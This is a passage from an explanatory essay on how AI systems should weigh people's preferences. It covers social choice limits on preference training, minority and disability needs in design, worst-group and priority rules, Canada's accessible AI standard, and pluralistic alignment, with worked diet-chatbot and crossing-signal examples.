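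Other steps in training can further reduce the minority's influence. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair, so the data omit the ten raters' preference. Even if the developer keeps every vote, the chatbot may give direct advice more than 90% of the time. If the original model gave both answers equally often, a standard setting of the penalty produces odds of 9 to 1 in favor of direct advice. Halving the penalty squares those odds to 81 to 1, so the chatbot gives direct advice almost 99% of the time.

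### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The Borda count is only one possible rule, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking has all the properties one might want. Suppose the rule must work for every combination of rankings, put A above B whenever everyone does, and order A and B only by how people rank those two. Any rule that meets these conditions makes one person a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.

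The Borda count has no dictator, but it breaks the requirement that the choice between A and B not depend on other options. Suppose the developer adds nine copies of the cautious diet answer, each worded slightly worse, so that all 100 raters prefer the original to any copy. Direct advice is still preferred to each of the other answers by 90% of raters, so it averages 90%. The original cautious answer is preferred to direct advice by 10% and to each copy by 100%, so it averages (0.1 + 9) ÷ 10 = 91%. It now ranks first, although 90 raters still prefer direct advice to it.

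Halpern and colleagues consider such near-copies a natural problem for chatbots, because language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it, but someone has to define how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

Taking a separate majority vote on each pair would remove the effect of other options, but the results might not form a ranking. If one rater prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and a third C to A to B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Nash learning*, a training method, handles such cycles by letting the chatbot vary its answers. It looks for a mixture that no other mixture would beat in an average vote.

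Arrow's theorem leaves room for counting preferences without arbitrary results. With only two options, majority rule satisfies all his conditions. It can also work with more options if people's preferences follow a suitable pattern. At the crossing, for instance, where everyone prefers green times closer to their own need, 10 seconds beats every other time by 95 votes to 5. The theorem also does not cover rules that use information beyond rankings, such as how much each person would gain or lose, measured on a common scale.

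Small minorities can therefore lose even when majority rule works perfectly, so the theorem is not their main difficulty. The slow walkers lose this way, and so do the ten raters when there are only two diet answers. Nash learning would not help the ten raters either, because direct advice beats the only alternative and the chatbot would always give it.

Some failures of preference training are worse than anything Arrow's theorem requires. In practice, one formula has to score every answer from its features, which limits the rewards it can assign. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Luise Ge and colleagues that, under such a restriction, training can rank B above A even though every rater prefers A. This can happen because misranking that pair lets the formula fit other comparisons better. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that researchers have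 restored guarantees against such failures by adapting a different voting rule to this setting, so a better method can solve this problem.

### Counting how much people care

One response to the diet example is to weight votes by intensity. If the raters reported their gains and losses accurately, the developer could choose the answer with the highest average benefit, which would be the cautious one. But the cautious answer wins only if direct advice would make each of the ten raters lose more than 9 units, and that threshold rises as the group shrinks, as it did at the crossing. If the group is small enough, a mild convenience for everyone else can still outweigh its losses.

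Developers would also need to measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Halpern and colleagues review several ways to learn more from raters than which of two answers they prefer. Under suitable assumptions, developers can learn how different kinds of preference are distributed in the population if each rater makes two comparisons, but not if each makes only one. The time a rater takes to choose may also be informative.

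Raters who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about the strength of their preferences than perfectly consistent raters do. Someone who makes occasional mistakes will choose a slightly better answer perhaps 60% of the time and a far better one almost always, while a perfectly consistent rater will choose the better answer every time in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report a related result by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, who studied how far the average benefit can fall below the best possible. For every rule that uses one comparison per rater, this worst-case loss grows as raters become more consistent. Nash learning keeps the loss as small as any such rule can.

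Asking people how much they care invites exaggeration. A rater who dislikes a chatbot's tone could claim to lose 20 units, and nobody could easily check. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A group that hates a religion might truthfully report great distress whenever the chatbot describes that religion politely.

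Raters can manipulate ordinary comparisons too. In the example with nine copies, two supporters of direct advice could falsely rate the original cautious answer below all its copies. Its average would fall from 91% to about 89%, and direct advice would win again with 90%.

Some rules remove the incentive to lie, but they ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a rule that picks a rater at random for each question and follows that person's choice. No rater can gain by lying, because a lie matters only when the liar is picked, and the liar then gets a worse answer. They prove that ordinary preference training has the same effect on people, on average, as this lottery. Their proof assumes that a person's benefit depends on a fixed set of features of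 the answer, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw. The result applies to a chatbot that varies its answers in line with the fitted probabilities, not to one that always gives the answer with the highest reward.

The lottery does badly when a few people care intensely and most people mildly prefer the opposite, as with the diet. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its loss compared with the best average result has no upper limit in such cases. But they found that this pattern did not generally arise in real choices about kidneys, food donations, car crashes and chatbot answers. This is reassuring about ordinary disagreements but weaker evidence about outliers, because the researchers inferred how much people cared from their choices. A person who always picks the cautious answer looks the same in that data whether a calorie limit is annoying or dangerous for them.

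### Rights as limits on the vote

Majorities can want things that no system should do. Visitors to the Moral Machine website preferred to save people of high status, and this preference was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a car that followed the majority's preferences would reproduce that inequality in its choices about whom to save.

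Most supporters of counting preferences reply that votes should have limits. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed a ban on choosing crash victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the public's strong preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues leave room for policymakers to overrule the public, but advise those who do to prepare an explanation for when a car kills a child. Noothigattu and colleagues use the vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle it. Freedman and colleagues let public preferences break ties, but not reduce the number of transplants.

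Wojtowicz and colleagues express such limits mathematically as a minimum level of benefit for each person. The developer chooses the best average result that leaves nobody below the minimum, which amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The table shows the effects of this rule and three others on the diet question, compared with always giving the cautious answer.

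| Rule | Share of direct advice | Each of the 90 | Each of the ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the answer with the higher reward | 100% | +1 | −20 | −1.1 |
| Follow a randomly drawn rater | 90% | +0.9 | −18 | −0.99 |
| Leave nobody worse off than with a coin toss | 50% | +0.5 | −10 | −0.55 |
| Choose the best average effect | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin-toss minimum works poorly here because it protects everyone equally. If the chatbot gave direct advice less than half the time, the 10 would be safer, but each of the 90 would fall slightly below their minimum. A chatbot that answers thousands of questions has more flexibility, since people can lose a little on one question and gain on another.

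Using comparisons of chatbot answers by 2,387 people, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that both ordinary training and maximizing the average benefit would leave some of these people worse off overall than random answers would. Guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit prevented this but lowered the average. The average fell further as the minimum rose, and a small number of people accounted for the drop.

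A right would normally be more selective than such a minimum. It would protect the ten raters' health but not the others' convenience, so the chatbot would always give the cautious answer. But someone has to decide which interests deserve this protection. If the majority decides, the right may not protect anyone from the majority. If a court or a company decides, an institution is again making the most important choice of values. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that minimums concentrate power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be.

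The wording of the question can reduce the need for such limits. The Moral Machine asked what the car should do, which invites people to consider everyone involved. A chatbot rater asked only to pick the more helpful answer may think only of their own needs. Some of the 90 would probably choose the cautious answer if they knew what direct advice did to the other ten, so a developer could tell them before they vote.

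### Whom the sample includes

Even a good rule for counting preferences gives a poor result if the voters are unrepresentative. Most Moral Machine users had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s, and only 27% of those who gave their details in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) were women. The researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population by sex, age, income and education, and found that the direction and order of nearly all the preferences stayed the same. This is good evidence that those four differences did not drive the main results, but it is little evidence about disabled people, since the reweighting did not include disability.

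A better sample helps when a group is missing or underrepresented, as in the college example, where the customers were richer than students overall. It cannot solve the problem in the diet example, because the ten raters may already be included in their true proportion. Random sampling can also miss a small group. If one person in 100 has a particular need, a random sample of 100 raters has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power 100) of including nobody who has it.

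Developers can recruit more raters from small groups than those groups' share of the population would give, which makes it easier to learn what their members need. But if each extra rater has a full vote, everyone's preferences no longer count equally, and someone has to justify how much extra influence the group should have.

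## The view that the people served worst should come first

One reason to give a small group more influence than its size alone would give it is that its members have more at stake. Blunt diet advice does most readers no harm, but it could cause a relapse in someone who has had an eating disorder. People who want to put the worst served first therefore object to counting everyone's preferences equally, but they disagree about what coming first means. Some want the people who bear the consequences to decide. Others judge a design by how it treats the people it fits least, regardless of who chose it.

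### Power for those who bear the consequences

Disability activists popularised the slogan "Nothing about us without us" in the 1980s and 1990s. Many of them also rejected the *medical model*, which attributes disability to a person's body, in favour of the *social model*, which attributes much of it to surroundings that other people designed for different bodies. At the crossing, applying the medical model would mean helping the five slow walkers to walk faster, while applying the social model would mean keeping the light green for longer. A doctor with expert knowledge of a condition may therefore still overlook solutions that involve changing the surroundings.

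The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, turned the slogan into a legal duty. Article 4(3), reproduced in *Article 4 General obligations* by ESCWA, a UN regional commission, requires states to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, including children, through their representative organisations. The duty covers laws, policies and other decisions on issues relating to disabled people, so it would presumably apply to a ministry that wanted software to score disability claims. In guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published among its documents, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, treats participation as a general obligation that also applies across the rest of the convention. It says that states should give priority to the views of disabled people's organisations on these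 issues.

Giving people priority still does not give them control over the decision. A ministry can consult them carefully, record every objection and buy the software anyway. The treaty also binds states, so a company that sells hiring software has no duty under article 4(3) to consult anyone.

*Design justice* goes further. Sasha Costanza-Chock, its best-known theorist, describes it as both a framework for analysing how design distributes benefits and burdens and a movement to distribute them more fairly. The Design Justice Network (2018), an association of practitioners, says in its principles that the people most harmed by design decisions tend to have the least influence on them. Its members commit to giving priority to the voices of the people a design directly affects.

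Costanza-Chock wants designers to be more diverse, the most affected people to lead the work, and their communities to own the results. On this view, hiring disabled engineers would not be enough, because even diverse teams tend to picture a user from the dominant group unless someone specifies otherwise, and their employer still has a financial reason to build for the largest or richest market.

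Designers often use substitutes for people left out of the design process. They write *personas*, which are short descriptions of invented users, or spend an hour in a wheelchair to find out what it is like. Costanza-Chock considers both poor replacements. A designer new to a wheelchair lacks a regular user's skills, so they overestimate what the user has lost and may propose a machine that imitates walking when the user would prefer a ramp. Workshops with real users can also go wrong if a firm collects a community's ideas and keeps the patents, profits and credit.

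This approach differs from value sensitive design, which considers everyone a system affects. Costanza-Chock gives the example of a project on gentrification. A conventional team might bring tenants facing eviction together with landlords and developers. A design justice team might interview all of them, but it would then work under the leadership of organisations that represent the people facing displacement. It might also conclude that nobody should build the system. The argument is partly that these people have a right to decide and partly that they know things outsiders would be unlikely to discover. The second part is an empirical claim about whether participation changes what designers build.

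### Judging a design by its worst result

The philosopher John Rawls gave the classic argument for putting the worst off first in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would then accept inequalities only if these most benefited the least advantaged. Similarly, people who did not know whether they would be fast or slow walkers could not time a pedestrian crossing light to suit themselves.

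The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend choosing the best average result. He would say that if you had an equal chance of being any of the 100 pedestrians, you should choose the green time with the best expected result and accept a 5% risk of being a slow walker. Rawls denied that people in that position would have any basis for such probabilities, and he thought they would refuse to gamble when the worst outcome might be intolerable. Being stranded in traffic may be intolerable, but waiting a little longer for a bus is not, so Rawls's argument is much stronger for some systems than for others.

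The worst-group rule applies a similar idea to design. Suppose the population has *k* groups, and *L*ᵢ(*d*) is the average loss that design *d* causes in group *i*. The rule is to choose the design that minimises

max(*L*₁(*d*), *L*₂(*d*), …, *L*ₖ(*d*)).

Ordinary training minimises *p*₁*L*₁(*d*) + … + *p*ₖ*L*ₖ(*d*), where *p*ᵢ is each group's share of the data.

At the crossing, let one missing second count as much as *w* spare ones. With a green time of *t* seconds, between 10 and 30, each of the 95 loses *t* − 10 and each of the five loses *w*(30 − *t*). The larger of these losses is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

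*t* = (10 + 30*w*) ÷ (1 + *w*).

The light stays green for 20 seconds if *w* is 1, 25 seconds if *w* is 3, and 29 seconds if *w* is 19. The formula doesn't include the sizes of the groups, so the town would choose the same time if only one person in a thousand walked slowly. This removes the disadvantage that small groups face when errors are added up.

The town still has to choose *w*, and the rule does not always favour the slow walkers. When *w* is above 19, minimising the total gives them the full 30 seconds, while the worst-group rule gives them slightly less. At 30 seconds the five would lose nothing and the 95 would have 20 spare seconds each, so the 95 would be the worst-served group by this measure. The rule protects whichever group is losing most, which depends on the choice of loss function.

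An engineer could apply this formula without ever meeting a slow walker. The result might be morally correct, but nobody would have authorised it. If the five controlled the signal, they might choose 20 seconds and a traffic island with a bench, perhaps because they also ride the buses that a longer light would delay. A supporter of design justice would accept that choice, while someone who applied the formula with a large *w* would call it a mistake. Costanza-Chock acknowledges that an inclusive process can produce something useless, and that people can love something designed without any participation.

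### The dense centre and the sparse edge

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, bases her argument about outliers on decades of asking people what they need to thrive and participate fully. She explains in University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average* that a plot of their answers looks like a starburst, with about 80% of the points crowded into the central 20% of the space and the other 20% scattered over the remaining 80%.

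On these figures, the centre is (80 ÷ 20) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 16 times as crowded as the edge. A person in the middle has many near neighbours, and whatever suits the neighbours will probably suit that person too. A person at the edge is far from both the average and most other people at the edge. The exact proportions shouldn't matter much, since they depend on where one draws the outer boundary. The argument depends only on a dense centre and a sparse edge, which seems a safe assumption about many human needs.

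Treviranus then explains how institutions came to treat the centre as a standard. The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet described an "average man" and regarded him as an ideal, so any departure from the average man's proportions or condition counted as deformity or disease. Quetelet thus treated what was common as what was right, as a majority norm does.

In an essay for the Inclusive Design Research Centre, Treviranus criticises the business writer Richard Koch for advising designers to serve the easy 80% of needs and ignore the "difficult 20%". Mass production makes devices cheaper and more reliable for people whose needs are near the average. Someone who loses their sight or dexterity may have to pay ten times as much to get online, for equipment that its maker could discontinue at any time. Research also favours people near the average, because its preferred methods need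 uniform groups and controlled conditions. The findings are accurate for them, less accurate for people further from the average, and wrong for those furthest from it.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (2024), Treviranus warns that risk assessors will dismiss harms to disabled people as anecdotal and as insignificant next to the majority's benefits. Small benefits to many people can outweigh these harms in a total, and statistical tests may fail to detect the harms at all.

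Suppose a system fails 10% of its users, including the only one who types with a head pointer. If her way of typing made no difference, she would still have had a 10% chance of failure. Researchers usually call a result significant only if its probability by chance is below 5%, so her failure does not qualify, and testing more average users won't change that. Letting her try again might, because two failures in a row would have only a 1% probability by chance if the attempts were independent. Testing many people once each is therefore part of the reason researchers overlook outliers, and they could correct this by studying a few unusual people repeatedly.

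Treviranus argues that even full proportional representation in the data would not solve the problem, and she reports that self-driving models grew more confident in a dangerous error after training on more data about wheelchair users. The crossing example partly supports her, because the town has perfect data on all 100 people, yet designing for the average still strands five of them. But a traffic signal has only one green time, and a system that can give different people different answers may well improve with more examples of unusual users. Her claim is therefore strongest where one result has to serve everyone, or where each outlier is unlike all the others.

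### Cutting down the peak

As a remedy, Treviranus proposes giving less weight to typical people. In her talk *We Count*, she describes an early experiment called the "lawnmower of justice", which removes the top of the bell curve so that a model's success depends less on being right about typical people and more on being right about those at the edges.

The town could do this by keeping only five of its 95 records of people who need 10 seconds. Minimising squared error would then give (5 × 10 + 5 × 30) ÷ 10 = 20 seconds, compared with 11 before. Counting each slow walker 19 times would give the same result. Keeping ten of the 95 would give about 17 seconds, so the number of records to keep is a value judgement about how much weight each group gets, and somebody has to make it.

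Treviranus says that systems which value the edge adapt better to change and detect risks earlier, but the talk gives no measurements. Research on a related technique, removing similar photographs from a training set to save money, suggests some caution. Orange's *FairDeDup limits social biases in AI models* reports that accuracy fell only from 93% to 92.8% at half the cost, which supports the idea that much of the centre is redundant. However, the removal could leave white male doctors over 40 overrepresented and make the model more likely to identify women of colour as nurses. The researchers designed FairDeDup to limit such biases while keeping the gain in speed. A lawnmower carries the same risk, because a cut based only on how similar the records are may remove the wrong people.

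### What Canada's standard requires

Treviranus also chaired the committee that wrote Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025), a voluntary standard. It defines *statistical discrimination* as the negative impact of statistical reasoning on people who are outliers or far from the average, and adds that proportional representation in data cannot fix it. Economists usually use the term more broadly, for any judgment of individuals by their group's average. The clauses below concern participation, equity and the choice of an alternative to AI.

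| Clause | What an organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 10.1 | Make it possible for disabled people to fill every role, from creating data to monitoring the system |
| 11.4.1 | Seek input from disabled people at every stage, starting when it first considers a system |
| 12.2.2 | Include disabled people whom the system may affect as active participants in decisions about risk |
| 12.5 | Pay disabled people or their organisations to test accessibility before use, and seek their feedback in all design decisions |
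| 12.8.3 | Set thresholds for unacceptable risk together with national disability organisations and expert bodies |
| 11.1 | Make the system comparably accurate, reliable and robust for disabled people, and report their results separately |
| 11.2.1 | Give priority to risks to disabled people, and not base the assessment solely on the majority |
| 11.2.2 | Recognise small harms that accumulate, and not postpone protection from serious harm because nobody can quantify it |
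| 11.2.6 | Obtain disabled people's informed consent to AI-assisted decisions about them, and offer equivalent alternatives |
| 11.4.3 | Let anyone affected request a decision without AI, or one that a person directly oversees and verifies |
| 12.11 | Offer access to people who understand disabled people's needs, and keep such staff when AI replaces human decisions |

Most of the clauses on participation require an organisation to consult disabled people, which is closer to article 4(3) than to design justice. Clause 12.1 adds that disabled people should sit on boards and management committees, but the standard uses "should" for recommendations. The thresholds in clause 12.8.3 come closest to sharing power, although the clause doesn't specify what happens if the organisation and its partners disagree.

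The equity clauses address Treviranus's worry about harms that nobody can measure, because under them uncertainty no longer excuses delay. Comparable performance is a weaker goal than it may appear, since a developer could achieve it by making a system worse for everyone except the worst-served group, which the worst-group rule never rewards.

The right to an alternative gives individuals the most power. Deaf people can insist on a human interpreter, and blind students can refuse exam software that watches their eye movements. Clause 11.4.3 covers everyone affected, so a person does not have to prove a disability to use it. Human officials can also apply majority norms, which is presumably why clause 12.11 requires expertise, but that clause covers only disabled people.

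According to Accessibility Standards Canada's *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, disabled people and members of other disadvantaged groups made up most of the committee, and organisations may adopt the standard in whole or in part. A bank could therefore adopt the testing clauses and leave out the costly right to a human decision. The agency cannot enforce any of the clauses, although a law could make them mandatory.

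### Who counts as worst served

A wealthy lawyer with a stammer may be among the people a speech recogniser serves worst, but she is not among the worst off in society. Rawls, who made the most famous argument for putting the worst off first, looked at people's prospects over a whole life, measured by goods such as income, wealth and opportunities. To simplify the theory, he also assumed that everyone's needs and capacities were within the normal range, so his argument initially left out many disabled people.

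Amartya Sen objected that a disabled person may be able to do much less than others with the same income, and proposed comparing what people are actually able to do and be. This suits the design of automated systems better than comparing incomes. A lawyer loses some time when dictation software fails, but the same failure on a welfare office's telephone line could leave a claimant unable to pay the rent.

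The Canadian standard gives priority to disabled people because harm affects them most. This rule is simple to apply, but it misses outliers without a disability, such as customers who pay more for insurance because of an apartment number. Treviranus's own definition covers anyone whose needs go unmet through situation, birth or accident. It would include these customers, but it would be much harder to check who qualifies.

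Supporters of design justice also have to compare harms, and must do so before choosing who leads. A longer green light for slow walkers might delay an ambulance, which would affect the patient inside. Someone has to decide that the slow walkers are the most directly affected before inviting them to lead. Costanza-Chock replies that communities with a problem are usually working on it already, so designers should join existing projects instead of choosing participants for new ones. This works where people have organised, but future ambulance patients can't easily do so because they don't yet know they will need one.

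The worst-group rule can also lead designers to misidentify who needs help when one group is harder to predict. Suppose a disease shows so few signs in one group that any system will miss at least 30% of their cases. Design A misses 30% of cases in this group and 29% in everyone else. Design B misses 31% and 5%, respectively. The rule favors A because 30 is less than 31, although B would find far more disease and do only slightly worse for the group. A designer can avoid this by comparing each group's result with the best that any design could achieve for it. If 5% is the lowest possible rate for everyone else, A is 24 points worse than necessary for them, while B is only 1 point worse than necessary for the group. But this requires estimating the best achievable result for each group, and data are scarcest for the smallest groups.

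### How much the majority may lose

The strict rule sets no limit on how much the majority can lose. Suppose direct diet advice benefits each of 90 people by 1 unit and harms each of the other ten by 0.01 units. The worst-group rule still requires the cautious answer, because direct advice would leave the ten slightly below zero. The 90 give up a total of 90 units to spare the ten a combined loss of 0.1.

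Rawls anticipated examples like this one and answered that he meant his principle for the basic institutions of society, where he did not expect such choices to arise. A system that decides who receives disability benefits might be part of those institutions, but a chatbot's tone is not. On this reading, his theory gives little support to using the worst-group rule for every product.

Others give the worst off extra weight without always putting them first, an approach the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *priority view*. In the example above, the ten would need more than 900 times the weight of the others to change the result. If each of the ten lost 20 units, as in the earlier version, equal weights would be enough. This approach seems more sensible than the strict rule because it distinguishes a relapse from a slight annoyance. However, the designer then has to defend a particular weight,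 which the strict rule seemed to make unnecessary.

Treviranus argues that the majority doesn't have to lose, because a system built for the people served worst needs fewer later repairs, copes better with surprises and costs less over time. That is plausible for a sensor that extends the green light only while someone is still crossing, since nobody else waits longer than necessary. But if it were true everywhere, far-sighted companies would build this way out of self-interest, and no rule of priority would be needed. The rule matters where helping a few people leaves everyone else worse off.

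### Who speaks for a varied group

Disabled people can have conflicting needs. A wheelchair user needs the pavement to slope down to the road without a step, while a blind person with a cane may rely on the step to find where the road begins. Many towns now add textured paving to the slope, which solves most of the problem, but a designer who had asked only wheelchair users might never have thought of it.

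Article 4(3) relies on representative organisations. The UN committee distinguishes organisations led by disabled people from charities that work on their behalf. Leaders whom members can question and remove are accountable in Binns's sense, unlike an adviser chosen by a company. But when an organisation decides by vote, members with the most common disability can outvote the others, which repeats the problem of majority rule on a smaller scale. People with severe intellectual disabilities may have trouble taking part, and someone with a very rare condition may have no organisation to join.

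Supporters reply with procedures for finding people who have been left out. The Canadian standard requires risk assessments to cover the broadest possible range of disabled people. Designers at the Inclusive Design Research Centre work in rounds and ask each time who is missing. These procedures make omissions less likely and are probably better than one large consultation at the start. They do not determine what to do when everyone is present and still disagrees, so a group with the power to decide needs its own rule for combining members' views.

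### When nobody can list the groups

The worst-group rule needs a list of groups. Treviranus points out that disabled people share no single characteristic that would mark them as a group in data, only their distance from the average. Dividing people into smaller groups soon stops helping, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 possible groups and twenty produce more than a million. In an ordinary data set, most of those groups would be empty or contain one person.

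Another version of the rule works without a list. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed training systems to limit the worst loss that any sufficiently large group could suffer, whoever belonged to it. In its simplest form, the designer picks a percentage and minimises the average loss of whichever people are doing worst, up to that share of the population. At the crossing, with missing and spare seconds counting equally, the choice of percentage determines the result:

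| Share of people protected | Best green time |
|---|---|
| The worst-off 5% | 20 seconds |
| The worst-off 10% | Any time from 10 to 20 seconds |
| The worst-off 20% | 10 seconds |

When the share is larger than the group of slow walkers, it also includes fast walkers, who dilute the losses of the five slow walkers. With a share of 20%, the slow walkers are no better off than under ordinary absolute error. A designer who wants to protect a group that nobody has identified therefore has to guess how small it might be.

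Choosing a tiny share to be safe creates a different problem, because one wrong record can then decide the design. Suppose a clerk mistypes a record, so that a person who needs 30 seconds appears to need 300. A designer who protects the worst-off 1% would set the light to 155 seconds, halfway between 10 and 300. Statisticians delete extreme values because many of them are errors like this one, but this also removes real people with extreme needs. Nobody can tell an error from a real need by the number alone, so somebody has to ask the person concerned, which makes the outcome strand depend on voice.

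The Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends testing systems on cases far from the statistical average and publishing the lowest subgroup accuracy alongside the average accuracy. It regards separate results for disabled people as necessary but insufficient, because they are still averages over a varied group. It also advises against relying on AI for people or situations unlike anything in the training data.

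Clause 11.4.3 of the Canadian standard lets individuals carry out part of that last recommendation themselves. Anyone who finds that a system does not fit them can ask for an alternative, so nobody has to list the groups in advance. But the person has to know that a system is involved and be able to refuse it. A job applicant could reasonably choose a human reader. A parent reported to a child-protection hotline could also ask for a human judgment, but the child whose safety depends on the decision may be too young to ask.

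## The view that one system should not settle the question for everyone

When a job applicant asks for a human reader, the automated system stays in place for everybody else. Pluralists would extend this idea so that people with different needs or values could have different systems, or different settings of one system. Fewer choices would then have to be made for everyone at once.

At the crossing, the town could give slow walkers a card that keeps the light green for 30 seconds. If the 100 pedestrians cross one at a time and the five slow walkers use their cards, the light is green for an average of (95 × 10 + 5 × 30) ÷ 100 = 11 seconds. A fixed green time of 11 seconds left those five 19 seconds short, but with the cards everyone has exactly enough. Here people need different amounts of the same thing, and a second setting is easy to add. The case for pluralism is harder when people disagree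 about what is good.

### Why not build in the true morality?

Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that developers should not try to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines. Gabriel reasons that a developer can only build in somebody's beliefs about value, and that these beliefs differ even among reasonable people, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Even if a developer found the true theory, evidence and argument alone would probably not convince everyone, so an AI system built on it would impose values on people who reject them. If the system were powerful enough, this could become a form of domination.

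Gabriel therefore wants principles that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are one candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. Developers could also put principles to a democratic vote, or ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position or beliefs. Gabriel doubts that a consensus on AI exists yet. A review of 84 ethics codes found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but that their interpretations of these differed. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

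This argument does not lead directly to separate systems for separate people. Gabriel seeks common principles, and thinks even national principles may be too narrow because some societies widely support oppressive practices. To justify separate systems, a pluralist has to add that common principles will leave many questions open, and that nobody needs to settle these for everyone if people can live with different answers. That seems right for a chatbot's tone, but much less obvious for the score a welfare office uses to flag fraud.

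The natural objection is that some values are right no matter who rejects them. If most people in a town believe that disabled people matter less, they are wrong, and a designer who looks for terms that everyone can accept is compromising with prejudice. Gabriel accepts much of this. He warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because past societies tolerated serious injustice. His approach also assumes that people are free and equal, which the prejudiced townspeople deny, so it imposes at least one value on people who don't share it, though the word "reasonable" partly obscures this.

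A pluralist can admit that some values must be imposed and still defend a narrower claim. Any fair agreement needs a few fixed values, such as equal standing and protection from violence, but a designer has no similar justification for imposing a view about religion or diet. This claim is weaker than a ban on imposing any values, and easier to defend. It also fits the distinction between correct and authorised values, because an engineer who was right about religion would still not be entitled to settle the question for everyone else.

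Gabriel's premise about persuasion is also open to doubt. Moral opinion changes, sometimes because of argument, so people who are not convinced now may be convinced later. But a designer usually has to choose before the argument is over. The more serious difficulty is that holding back is not always neutral, since a town that leaves the light at 10 seconds because residents disagree still imposes that timing on them.

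### Three kinds of pluralist model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a language model could be pluralist. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

| Form | What the model does | What a test checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents several reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access | Whether it covers the views people hold |
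| Steerable pluralism | Follows a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | Whether the answer is faithful to that priority |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives the three answers as often as the population does, say 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Whether the shares match |

The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A view that one person in 100 holds might fail the second test, so this form can still leave out small minorities.

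In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models cover people's views. They asked 1,208 Americans about 60 disputed questions, on topics such as gun control, and grouped participants by which of one another's statements they agreed with. Participants rated how well the answers of eight models represented their own view. A view counted as covered if the people who held it gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The models each covered 35% to 41% of views on average. The best answers from all eight together covered only about 69%.

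An answer's score depends heavily on how one counts views. The researchers found six views on gun control. An answer that covered only the largest, held by 61% of participants, and another held by 5% would score 33% (2 ÷ 6) if each view counted equally, and 66% if each counted by its number of supporters. Counting views equally protects small groups better, but it also rewards a model for including very rare opinions.

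*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model trained to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of several models. But more perspectives are not always better for the reader. An answer to the diet question that includes both the calorie limit and the cautious advice would still show the calorie limit to someone who has had an eating disorder.

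A steerable model could help that person if they told it about their history. But it would have to follow the request faithfully, and a changed answer is poor evidence that it did. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model told to answer for a particular group may fall back on a stereotype. They recommend including test questions on which groups barely differ, to check whether the model exaggerates differences. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) tested models by having them write reviews as different invented people. The best model raised 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered a considerably smaller share of the reviewers' whole perspectives.

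Organisations can steer models too. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that in one area of decision-making, models that differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's values produced similarly accurate outputs. A welfare office that checked only the decisions might therefore not notice that its model was applying someone else's priorities.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but a strange way to give advice. A model that matched the 100 raters would give direct diet advice 90% of the time, no matter who asked, just as it would if it followed a randomly chosen rater each time.

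A model can also match the whole population well while misrepresenting groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swapped the two figures would still match the overall 50%. Their review of 70 works found none that both met their criteria and tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country or subgroup. So there may be very little evidence on whether models represent disagreements among disabled people.

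### Choosing the jury

A chatbot can give two people different answers, but a website has to remove a comment for everyone or leave it up. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for such cases, in which whoever operates a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) chooses whose judgments it predicts.

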